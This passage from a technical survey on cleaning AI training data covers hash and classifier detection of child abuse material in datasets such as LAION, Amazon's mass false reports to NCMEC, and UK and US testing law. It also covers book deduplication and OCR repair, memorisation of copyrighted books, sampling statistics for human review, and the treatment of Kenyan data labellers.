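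LAION withdrew the collection and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had stored cryptographic hashes of the original images in early 2023 and could compare them with lists from other organisations without opening a single link. LAION (2024) reports these matches:

| Source of the list | Hashes on the list | Links matched |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
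| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, without overlaps | – | 2,236 |

At least 1,089 of the removed links, nearly half, matched only Thiel's list and neither of the two large lists, which together contained more than 16 million hashes. A likely reason is that LAION could match only identical files, whereas Thiel had also used perceptual hashes, embeddings and a classifier.

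LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to CSAM known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. The bound holds only for exact copies of the listed files, since a resized copy of a known image would not have matched.

If LAION had removed only the suspected links, anyone could have found links to abuse images by comparing the old list with the corrected one. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million pairs that had both a very high score for explicit content and suspicious words in the caption. Only about one in 29,000 of the missing entries is a suspected link. A second version with a lower threshold leaves out 176 million pairs.

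Correcting the list didn't change the models that developers had already trained on it. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk, partly because its training data contained CSAM and partly because it had learned from explicit images of adults alongside ordinary images of children. A model can combine the two, so removing every illegal picture would not be enough. Thiel suggests that developers of image generators consider leaving out either explicit images or images of children.

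### Why hash matching finds only known material

A hash list covers only images that police or a child-safety organisation have already found and classified. A new photograph of abuse is not on the list, even if its subject closely resembles that of a listed image. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), border officers can scan a phone for images in a police database within about 15 seconds, but the scan will not detect a recent image that nobody has added to the database.

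AI-generated images add to the problem because each one is new, so a list of older images would not help a company find them. They can also end up back in a training corpus. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action alleging that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on abusive images that Grok had generated.

Finding new child sexual abuse material requires a classifier. Thorn offers one, and OpenAI released its own in November 2026, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. A classifier only gives a probability, so someone with legal permission still has to check the images before anyone can treat them as confirmed.

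### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models. It compared them with hashes of known child sexual abuse material and flagged 1,098,047 items. Amazon removed them all and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and found that the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) were false positives. Amazon (2026) said in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that it had withdrawn the false reports.

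Amazon chose a broad threshold to avoid missing anything. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's investigation, quotes a spokesperson calling the threshold "over-inclusive".

The simple 64-bit hash described earlier shows how much the match threshold can matter. If the bits of unrelated pictures were random, two hashes would differ in at most 5 places about once in 2 trillion comparisons, and in at most 10 places about once in 100 million. Checking a billion images against 16 million listed hashes takes 16 quadrillion comparisons, which would give about 7,000 false matches with a limit of 5 and about 160 million with a limit of 10. Working systems use longer hashes and real pictures are not random, so these numbers don't apply to Amazon, but a looser threshold still produces more false matches. As with other rare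 content, false matches can outnumber real ones even when the false-match rate is tiny.

The mistakes hardly mattered for training, because a million harmless images are a small loss from a collection of billions, but they mattered much more to NCMEC, which passes reports to the police. The centre received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, most of them from Amazon. Fallon McNulty, who runs its reporting service, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no information about where the images came from and that the reports were "inactionable". Other companies sent far fewer reports, with more detail.

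Amazon said in January 2026 that it didn't have the information needed for an actionable report. By April it had given NCMEC the available web addresses for the confirmed images, so it could evidently recover some of that information. It also says it has reduced its false-positive rate.

A developer can avoid much of this damage by deleting images that meet a broad threshold but reporting only those that meet a stricter test or that trained, authorised reviewers confirm. The developer would need legal advice on how long it may hold a suspected image while checking it.

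### How the public misread the figures

In July 2025, a *New York Times* headline described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and the article reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the misunderstanding to a box on the reporting form labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for generated images, for users' attempts to make them, and for real photographs found in training data.

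The newspaper corrected its story the next day to say that the figure included attempts as well as finished images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still left out training data. The press release for a Senate bill repeated the original error.

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78% of the 485,000 reports did not. The new account was misleading in a different way, because it suggested that Amazon might have found hundreds of thousands of real abuse images. Amazon had already said that a high share were false positives, but the public did not learn how high until Amazon published the results of its review.

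NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed form. It also said that Amazon's reports had not included the file or its hash, so a better form alone would not have solved the problem.

### Who may view, store or test

Most US institutions are not allowed to view suspected CSAM to verify it, according to the AI Incident Database, so researchers rely on hashes and send matches to organisations that are. Technology companies must report suspected material to NCMEC. Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was sure how the law applies to a laboratory that unknowingly stores a thousand illegal images among several billion, because legislators had more deliberate possession in mind.

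Testing a finished model is also risky, because a successful test can produce an illegal image. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Arkansas makes an exception for such tests, but the exception doesn't protect a company from federal law. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill in the US Senate, would have a federal agency write voluntary guidance on finding and removing known CSAM from training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. PolicySoup's *S. 2381 (119th) Bill Overview* adds that the bill would give companies limited legal protection, and shows that it had not yet reached a floor vote.

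Britain has gone further on testing with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The Act makes it a crime to possess or supply an image generator adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also lets the government authorise organisations to test whether models can produce such material. Before the Act, companies that ran these tests were breaking the law or taking a serious legal risk, as Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

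The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that before anyone can test under the Act, ministers must make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, and then authorise each tester. Ministers can set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. The defence covers tests of what a technology can produce, so it doesn't appear to let a developer keep suspected images from a training collection to study them or improve a filter.

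Researchers are also looking for tests that avoid the legal problem. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, describes a way to check whether an image generator has harmful abilities without asking it to produce an image.

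## Cleaning books

Books are long, and the same work often appears in several editions, scans and collected volumes. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, averaging about 246,000 tokens each. Deleting a whole document because of one bad paragraph might remove a few hundred words from a web dataset, but it removes several hundred pages from this one. Older books also have to go through optical character recognition (OCR), which turns page images into text and misreads some words, so two scans of the same book rarely produce identical text.

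### Editions and scanning errors

In *Cleaning Dirty Books*, Kim, Pethe and colleagues (2021) searched for duplicates among 96,635 English fiction texts from HathiTrust, a digital library that pools scans from many universities. They found that 58,808 of the texts were scans of only 17,136 books, so keeping one copy of each would remove 43% of the collection. Because catalogues contain mistakes and titles vary between editions, they compared the text of books by the same author and matched those that shared at least half of their five-word sequences.

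Developers also have to decide when two editions count as the same book. Cargnelutti and colleagues treated editions as duplicates if their text was nearly identical, but not if one had clear additions. Their software gave each volume a hash that similar texts often share, then rejected matches that differed in language, or by 15% or more in length. A manual check of 100 groups found 97% accuracy. The software identified 41,366 surplus volumes, 3.84% of the collection. One library probably holds fewer copies of the same novel than dozens of libraries together, though the two projects also used different methods.

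Scanning errors can hide duplicates because one misread word changes all five of the five-word sequences that contain it. In legible passages of scanned Polish, Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured an error rate of 4.7% of words. Suppose two scans of a book each have that rate, with errors scattered independently:

1. A five-word sequence survives in both scans with probability 0.953¹⁰, or 0.62.
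2. The Jaccard similarity of the two texts is 0.62/(2 − 0.62), or 0.45.
3. MinHash with 8 bands of 8 rows would find only about 1% of such pairs.

Real errors tend to cluster on bad pages, which leaves more sequences intact. Kim and colleagues found that duplicates in their English fiction usually overlapped by close to 100%, so the problem depends heavily on scan quality.

The choice of which copy to keep also matters. Kocur kept the longest, a simple rule that could favour a scan full of stray characters. Kim and colleagues lined up the copies and used GPT-2, a language model, to pick the more plausible version of each sentence that differed. Its choices matched those of human judges on 85% of sentence pairs.

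### Duplicates in Wieszcz-XIX

Wieszcz-XIX contains about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, mostly from scanned periodicals. Books and pamphlets make up 2% of the scanned documents and 10% of their text, but periodicals have the same problems of reprinting and repeated scanning.

Kocur started with 298,102 documents and ran MinHash on their five-word sequences, using 8 bands of 8 rows and a similarity threshold of 0.8. This found 411 clusters of duplicates. Keeping only the longest document in each removed 418 documents, or 0.225% of the text. Typical duplicates were three uploads of the same Google scan, or one newspaper issue that libraries had catalogued under several identifiers.

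Kocur then set aside a random 1% of the cleaned corpus, 2,944 documents, for testing language models. To check that the models would not see this text in training, Kocur measured each document's containment, the share of its five-word sequences that also occur anywhere in the training text. Reflection's check for benchmark questions uses a similar one-sided measure. At first, 51 documents scored at least 0.9. Kocur moved every document that scored 0.5 or more back into the training data and repeated the test until no document scored that high, moving 180 documents in total, about 6% of the sample.

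MinHash had missed these documents for several reasons. Some were copies of newspaper issues with a similarity of about 0.75, just under the threshold. Even at a similarity of 0.8, this arrangement of bands misses 23% of pairs. MinHash also misses short texts inside long ones. If a 200,000-word anthology reprints a 20,000-word story, their similarity is only about 0.1, even though the anthology includes the whole story (a containment of 1).

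Containment is also less affected by scanning errors. In the example of two error-filled scans, each text has a containment of 0.62 in the other, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

If the sample was typical, about 18,000 documents in the corpus are at least half repeated, more than 40 times as many as Kocur removed. Kocur's procedure protected the test set but left this repetition in the training data. A developer shouldn't necessarily delete all these documents. When two documents match, each is contained in the other, so deleting both would lose the text. The test also pools all the training text, so a newspaper issue can score highly because its notices appeared in many other issues, even if no single issue resembles it.

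Neither method recognises editions with different spelling. Many older Polish texts have "komisya" where modernised ones have "komisja", and enough changes like this leave few five-word sequences in common. Jumbled layouts also cause missed matches. Kocur could not correct nine of 20 sampled passages because of problems such as the OCR software interleaving lines from two columns. *Reception Reader* (2023) reports a related problem in early modern British publications, where OCR errors split long reused passages into several shorter matches.

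### Anthologies and quotations

An anthology can link unrelated books into one cluster. If it contains two novels that were also published separately, all three volumes join the same cluster, and the software keeps only one. Kim and colleagues therefore set aside 11,382 anthologies before clustering. They recognised anthologies by title phrases such as "Works of", or by finding a long book that matched shorter ones whose titles shared no words with its own.

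Comparing paragraphs avoids this mistake and finds much more repetition. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, divided the Harvard volumes into 1.39 billion short paragraphs and looked for near-identical ones. About 57% of the books contained at least one repeated paragraph, but in 80% of books repeated paragraphs made up less than 5% of the total. John Galsworthy's play *The Pigeon*, for example, appeared in three separate volumes and in an anthology of three plays.

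Keeping only one copy of each paragraph would remove 73 million paragraphs, about 5% of the total, including many quotations. Among longer repeated paragraphs in Latin, 39% were in books written mainly in another language, which suggests that scholars were quoting them. Deleting a quotation would leave a commentary without the passage it discusses. Lowry-Duda and colleagues therefore labelled repeated paragraphs so that each developer can decide whether to remove them. They left these paragraphs in place, except for 40,128 copies of a notice about library fines.

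### BookCorpus

Books that have never been on paper can have simpler duplicates. BookCorpus, a collection of free self-published novels and other ebooks from the website Smashwords, was part of the training data for Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. Its creators reported 11,038 books, but *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) found only 7,185 different ones. Of these, 2,101 appeared twice and six appeared five times. Nearly all the copies were identical files, so hashing would have caught them. In the paper's examples, the same book was in several genre folders.

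BookCorpus also overrepresented romance, which made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. These shares are distorted by books filed under several genres. Removing duplicates would not necessarily correct the imbalance, because the creators had selected only free books of at least 20,000 words. Romance still made up 18% of a later version.

### Repairing scanned text

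Before looking for repeated paragraphs, Lowry-Duda and colleagues repaired the Harvard text in several ways.

| Problem | How the software finds it | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pages scanned twice | Compares hashes of the pages in each volume | 2.0 million pages |
| Words split at line ends | Uses letter patterns from the language and the book to choose whether to join them | 2.3 billion hyphens |
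| Repeated headings | Looks for at least three similar lines at page edges within five pages | 273 million lines |
| Page numbers | Looks for short numeric lines near the top or bottom | 434 million numbers |

The software joined the two halves of the word at about 89% of line-end hyphens, so a rule that always joined them would have damaged many compound words. The page-number rule made mistakes in an arithmetic handbook. It removed an average of 8.7 numbers per page because the OCR software had put each cell of the multiplication tables on its own line.

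This pipeline doesn't correct misread letters. Kim and colleagues built a system that does, and it fixed more than six errors for each one it introduced. But it also flagged deliberate spellings, such as "Tat will pe wrong" in a character's dialect. Correcting those would change how the character speaks.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues instead scored each paragraph by how hard a small language model found it to predict. Garbled text scores high, but so does old text. The median fell from about 2.5 bits per byte for 17th-century books to 1.0 by the middle of the 20th century. A single cut-off would remove old books along with bad scans, so they recommend comparing paragraphs within each book. Their ready-made filtered version drops the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of each book's paragraphs, so even a perfectly scanned book loses about a fifth of them.

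### Removing a book, a passage or nothing

Filters designed for web pages work badly on whole books. Bandy and Vincent found 984,028 sentences in BookCorpus that contain a word from a common list of obscenities, an average of 89 such sentences per book. Deleting every document with a listed word would probably remove most of the novels.

Classifiers have a similar problem. One that reads 1,024 tokens at a time would divide an average Harvard volume into about 240 pieces. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces at random, it would flag at least one piece in 91% of harmless books of that length. Averaging the scores over the whole book can miss an explicit chapter, because one chapter out of thirty barely changes the average.

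Researchers do not seem to have published experiments comparing removing whole books with removing only passages, so the choice depends mostly on how each option would affect the text.

| Book | Remove the book | Remove the passage | Remove nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel with one explicit chapter | Loses the other chapters | Later chapters may refer to missing events | The model learns to write the explicit text |
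| History that quotes racist sources | Loses the historian's account and criticism | Leaves criticism of missing claims | The model sees the claims with the criticism |
| Medical textbook | Loses a whole reference work | Leaves gaps in the clinical explanation | The model learns some facts that people could misuse |

Removing the chapter is a reasonable compromise for the novel, though token-level masking might preserve more of the story. The history is best left whole because the surrounding chapters already supply the context that a rewritten web page would need. The textbook should also stay, except for any passage that falls under a narrow policy on weapons.

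A racist pamphlet without a historian's commentary is a harder case. Kocur kept such sources to preserve the language and outlook of the period. One of the resulting models produced an antisemitic stereotype when a prompt named "the Jewish question in Galicia". With neutral prompts, the largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of 2,577 continuations. Kocur read 32 of those and judged three prejudiced, which would suggest a rate of about 1% of all continuations, though the sample is tiny. These models had no post-training, and Kocur advises against offering them to the public without a filter.

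### Books that models can reproduce

Models can reproduce long stretches of a few books and almost nothing from most others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, then repeated this throughout the book. The table shows, for three of the models, how much of two novels lay in passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%. All three had trained on a collection that contained both novels.

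| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Commercial models can also reproduce books. In tests from August and September 2025, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered between 4% and 96% of one Harry Potter book from each of four models. Most of its experiments with other books recovered no more than 10%.

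Copies that deduplication missed could plausibly explain the differences between books, since memorisation rises steeply with the number of copies. Cooper and colleagues did not count copies in the training data, but they found that models from several companies reproduced the same famous passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which many websites quote. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced Bible verses and part of a Barack Obama speech quoted in one of the test books. Removing a book from the training data therefore doesn't remove passages quoted elsewhere.

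*Hubble* (2025) offers some indirect support for this explanation. It reports that a 1-billion-parameter model memorised popular and unpopular books about equally, and that 8-billion-parameter models memorised only slightly more of the popular ones. Popularity alone may therefore matter less than the extra copies that come with it, although much larger models could behave differently.

Missed copies can't explain all of the book text that models reproduce. Llama 3.1 reproduced far more of Harry Potter than the similarly sized Llama 1, possibly because its corpus contained more copies or because it trained more times on the same copies. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that many of the passages models reproduced appeared in web collections only in slightly altered form, which an exact search would miss. But the longest passages were almost entirely absent from those collections, which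 suggests that the models had trained on complete books.

A containment test could find the scattered excerpts that comparing whole books with one another would miss. A developer could measure how much of each web page is contained in the books that models reproduce most, and limit how many of the overlapping pages to keep.

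## What people have to review

People can't read a training corpus, or even everything a filter removes from one. In the earlier example of a billion documents, the classifier with 95% recall flagged 10.94 million. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 91,000 hours, or some 46 working years of 2,000 hours. Even 30 seconds is optimistic. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports a median document length of 1,129 bytes in its multilingual corpus. In English that is nearly 200 words, which takes most people longer than 30 seconds to read.

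A large company could hire 46 people for a year to review the documents, but it would need more people for second opinions, and they would have to redo much of the work whenever someone changed the policy or the threshold. More than nine in ten of the documents would also turn out to be harmless. People therefore read small samples and make the decisions that software applies to everything else.

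### Writing the policy

A mistake in the removal policy affects every label and every classifier trained on those labels, so the policy is worth testing before use. The developer drafts it with someone who knows the subject, then asks two people to apply the draft separately to the same few hundred documents, including difficult ones. Where they disagree, the policy probably needs a clearer rule or another example. The next draft should be tested on new documents, because the first batch has already shaped the rules. Once labelling starts, the developer should give each change a version number so that nobody mixes labels made under different rules.

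Some subjects need outside experts. In 2025, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave AI companies training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for their pretraining filters. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that this material directly informed the design of several frontier models. They say the work reduces a model's capacity for catastrophic misuse and preserves its beneficial abilities, but they don't name the models or give measurements.

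SecureBio also develops tests of dangerous biological knowledge, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The leading AI companies cite its tests in their safety documents. If the same experts choose a filter's topics and write the test questions, the filter may look more effective than it is. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a similar problem because it drew on papers from a collection that also included sources for the test. A developer can reduce this risk by adding questions from experts who haven't seen the topic list.

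### Labelling examples for a classifier

Random sampling is a slow way to find examples of rare material. If one document in 1,000 is harmful, collecting 1,000 harmful examples means reading about a million documents, which takes 8,300 hours. Collecting them takes about 96 hours if reviewers read only documents flagged by a rough filter, 9% of which are actually harmful.

Mendu and colleagues used this shortcut to build their expert-labelled test set. They wrote a prompt meant to catch anything possibly harmful, and it reduced a million random web pages to about 50,000 candidates. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience, labelled every page in the final set. The prompt had missed nothing harmful in an earlier trial on about 200 pages, but that is too few to rule out a miss rate of 1% or 2%. Any harmful page it missed could not enter the test set, so the published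 recall figures may be slightly too high.

A developer can follow much the same procedure:

1. Collect candidates with a loose filter, and add some random documents that it didn't flag.
2. Have two people label each document without seeing the other's answer.
3. Ask a third person to settle the differences.
4. Set some of the labelled documents aside for testing, and never train on them.
5. Train the classifier, look for the documents it gets wrong, and label more like them.

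### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers who agree on most documents may still disagree about most of the harmful ones. Suppose each reviewer flags 100 out of 1,000 documents, and 60 of those are the same. They agree on 920 documents, or 92%. But if each had flagged 100 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction and works with more than two reviewers, or when some reviewers skipped documents. Mendu and colleagues' experts reached an alpha of 0.77.

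The best remedy depends on why people disagree. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two doctoral researchers in computer science labelled the data, and some disagreements arose because one of them didn't know an obscure harmful phrase. A glossary would fix that. Other cases depended on context missing from the text, and the two researchers labelled these non-harmful after discussing them. A developer filtering weapons instructions might prefer to label such cases harmful, and should say so in the guidelines so that reviewers don't each choose their own default.

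Training can't remove every difference between reviewers. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that the demographics of workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, measurably affected how they labelled posts about US elections. Agreement was especially weak for subjective categories such as satire. More training and practice would probably have helped, but a different group of well-trained people might still have produced different labels.

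Majority voting hides this problem. If one of five reviewers recognises a slur against their own community and the other four don't, the vote produces the wrong label with apparently strong support. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) measures what it calls annotator isolation, the average share of reviewers who label a message differently from the majority. A developer who keeps the original labels as well as the final ruling could similarly count how often each reviewer disagrees with the majority. Someone who often disagrees may be careless or may know something the others don't, so an adjudicator should read some of the disputed documents before discarding that person's labels.

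### Estimating errors from samples

To find out how often a filter deletes legitimate text, people need to read a random sample of what it removed. The sample size depends on the expected error rate p and the acceptable margin d. For 95% confidence, it is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If about 5% of the removals are mistakes and the developer wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, the sample size n is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.01², or about 1,825 documents. Reading them takes roughly 15 hours at 30 seconds each. The sample size is practically the same whether the filter removed a million documents or a billion. If the error rate turned out to be 91%, as in the billion-document example, the same sample would measure it to within 1.3 percentage points.

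The formula assumes that the documents are independent. A thousand pages from one wrongly blocked website count almost as a single mistake, so the sample should cover many sites. The error rate for a particular subject can also be much higher than the overall rate. If 2% of the removed documents are medical, a sample of 1,825 contains only about 36 of them, which is too few to measure the error rate for medical text with any precision, so the developer has to sample medical documents separately.

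Harmful documents that the filter missed are much harder to count. In the same example, the filter kept 989 million documents, of which 50,000 are harmful, or about one in 20,000. A random sample of 1,825 of these documents has a 91% chance of containing no harmful ones. When a sample of n documents contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that would allow for 1.6 million harmful documents, which is more than the collection contained before filtering.

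To estimate the number of misses within 20%, reviewers would have to find about 96 of them, because the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number found. Finding that many would mean reading about 1.9 million documents, which would take eight working years. If the reviewers also wrongly called 1% of harmless documents harmful, they would report about 19,000 false alarms alongside the 96 real misses, so someone would have to check each apparent miss again.

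A targeted sample is more practical. Suppose 10 million of the retained documents scored just below the threshold, and these include 40,000 of the 50,000 misses. A random sample of 10,000 from this group would contain about 40 harmful documents and take 83 hours to read. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 40,000, with a margin of error of about 12,000. Reviewers can sample several groups this way and add the estimates.

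The other 979 million documents contain 10,000 misses that the classifier scored as clearly harmless. To look for those, reviewers need a method that doesn't rely on the classifier's score, such as searching for documents that resemble known misses. They can find examples this way but can't calculate a total from them, because the search doesn't give every document a known chance of selection.

Sampling both sides is easier when the unwanted material is more common. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did this with posts from the social network Bluesky. Two researchers labelled every post and a third settled disagreements, with a kappa of 0.813. They judged 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated and 2.7% of random posts to be unsafe. At 2.7%, a sample of 1,825 posts would contain about 49 unsafe ones, enough for a useful estimate.

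### Choosing trusted sources

People can also clean a corpus by choosing what goes into it. The best-documented large example is ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus used to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022. BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, built ROOTS from text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants selected and documented the sources of about 62% of the text.

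BigScience ran hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Participants added 252 entries to a shared catalogue and also proposed 456 websites. Together with the home pages in the catalogue, these made 614 web domains, and the team took their pages from existing Common Crawl archives. Only 539 domains yielded any text. After cleaning, the team dropped those with less than 2 megabytes, leaving 147 website datasets.

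For each source, participants chose a set of cleaning functions. A visual tool showed them how each function changed individual documents and how much it removed, so they could adjust the function before applying it to all the documents. The team also inspected the sources by hand and removed overlaps, such as a collection that appeared in both raw and processed form.

The remaining 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of text crawled from the web. BigScience used only the 13 languages for which native speakers had supplied filter settings. Contributors adapted the word list for each language to catch pornographic spam instead of sexual vocabulary in general, and favoured precision over recall. The filters removed 5.2% of documents in Basque and 48.8% in Bengali. Even after filtering, the English part of OSCAR contained more words from the list than the catalogue sources did, which suggests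 that careful selection of sources can partly replace filtering.

Careful selection couldn't overcome the shortage of text in some languages. English still made up 30% of ROOTS, while the African language group had only 0.4 gigabytes. Human care also didn't prevent a software bug that restricted the GitHub code to programs under one family of licences.

A developer following this approach would ask speakers or subject experts to nominate sources and record where each came from and who may use it. Someone should then read random documents from every source, because even a respected website can have spam in its comments, or its text may have been extracted incorrectly.

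### Choosing a thousand examples by hand

Manual selection is easier in post-training, where the datasets can be tiny. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and took most of the others from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum.

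The researchers used software to select Stack Exchange answers, keeping highly rated ones of between 1,200 and 4,096 characters and dropping those written in the first person. They picked Reddit examples by hand because witty or trolling answers often get the most votes there.

People comparing answers to 300 prompts rated LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. To test whether selection mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained one smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale of helpfulness. Adding more examples without adding variety helped little.

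The set was weaker on safety. It included 13 malicious or toxic requests with handwritten answers that fully or partly refused them. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

In a similar result from 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a pool of 59,000, and a model trained on the selection did about as well as one trained on the full pool. Refusals seem to need more than a small final dataset, though, because Maini and colleagues found that even harmless further training can weaken them. A small, careful set can teach a capable model how to answer, but the pretraining corpus still needs cleaning.

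### Confirming reports with legal consequences

Software can delete a suspected image of child abuse without a person confirming it, but a report to the authorities can start a police investigation. Amazon's reviewers eventually confirmed fewer than 1% of the items the company had reported.

The software should isolate a suspected file so that ordinary staff can't open it, and record its web address, its hash and the test that flagged it. Only trained reviewers with legal permission, or an outside organisation that has it, should look at the file. The report should state whether a person has confirmed the match. Before the first scan, lawyers need to settle the time limits for keeping and reporting files.

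### The people who read disturbing material

Labelling harmful text exposes people to much more of it than checking what a filter kept does. At 30 seconds per document, a reviewer reads 960 documents in an eight-hour day. Of these, 86 would be harmful if the rate is 9%, and about 800 if the rate is the same as among Bluesky's moderated posts. A developer can limit this exposure by calculating how many labels it needs and stopping there.

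The best-known account of this work is Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), an investigation for TIME. From November 2021, Sama, a Kenyan outsourcing firm, labelled tens of thousands of text excerpts for OpenAI. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) reports that Sama paid the labellers between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped develop a tool for tagging problematic content.

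Most of the resulting court cases concern people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, but they raise the same question of who is responsible for outsourced reviewers. Daniel Motaung, whom Sama recruited from South Africa in 2019, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* describes his post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression, and his claim that the job advertisements did not warn of disturbing content. Sama denies the allegations, and Meta says it never employed him.

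Kenyan courts have so far kept Meta in the cases. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, describes a second lawsuit by 183 moderators, in which a judge held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they used its software. In an interim ruling in June 2023, the court ordered psychological care for moderators. In September 2024, Meta lost its appeal over whether the cases could proceed in Kenya. Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) reports that the employment court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in April 2026.

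The disputes now extend to AI training. In August 2026, 30 moderators sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings over work that included training AI on recordings from Meta's smart glasses (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, wants compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Kenyan labellers have formed their own Data Labelers Association, which campaigns against low pay (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). Their jobs are also insecure. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi when it lost a contract with Meta (Capital FM, 2026, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*).

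A new international standard may help some of these workers. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention 193 on platform work, which covers pay, safety and health, social security and management by algorithm (Human Rights Watch, *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work*, 2026). It applies to both employees and the self-employed (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193*, 2026), and data work is among the jobs it addresses (Digital Watch, *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*). But countries must first ratify the convention and put it into national law (Garcia, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, 2026). Because its rules are for digital labour platforms, it may also do little for people who work in an outsourcing firm's office.

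Even before ratification, a developer can require contractors to describe the material in job advertisements. It can also give outsourced reviewers the same health care as its own staff, which is one of Motaung's demands.

### What language models can take over

Language models already do most of the labelling in some pipelines, including the one for Beam. They can also reduce people's exposure by sorting out the easy cases first.

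Comparisons with human labels are encouraging, although they often cover easier or different tasks. Zhou and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 which of two answers was better. Pairs of people agreed 78% to 82% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 78% to 79% of the time. They measured agreement on only 50 examples, and choosing the more helpful answer is a different task from recognising harm. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* reports a consistency of 0.81 between an automated moderation service and human labels of harmful content.

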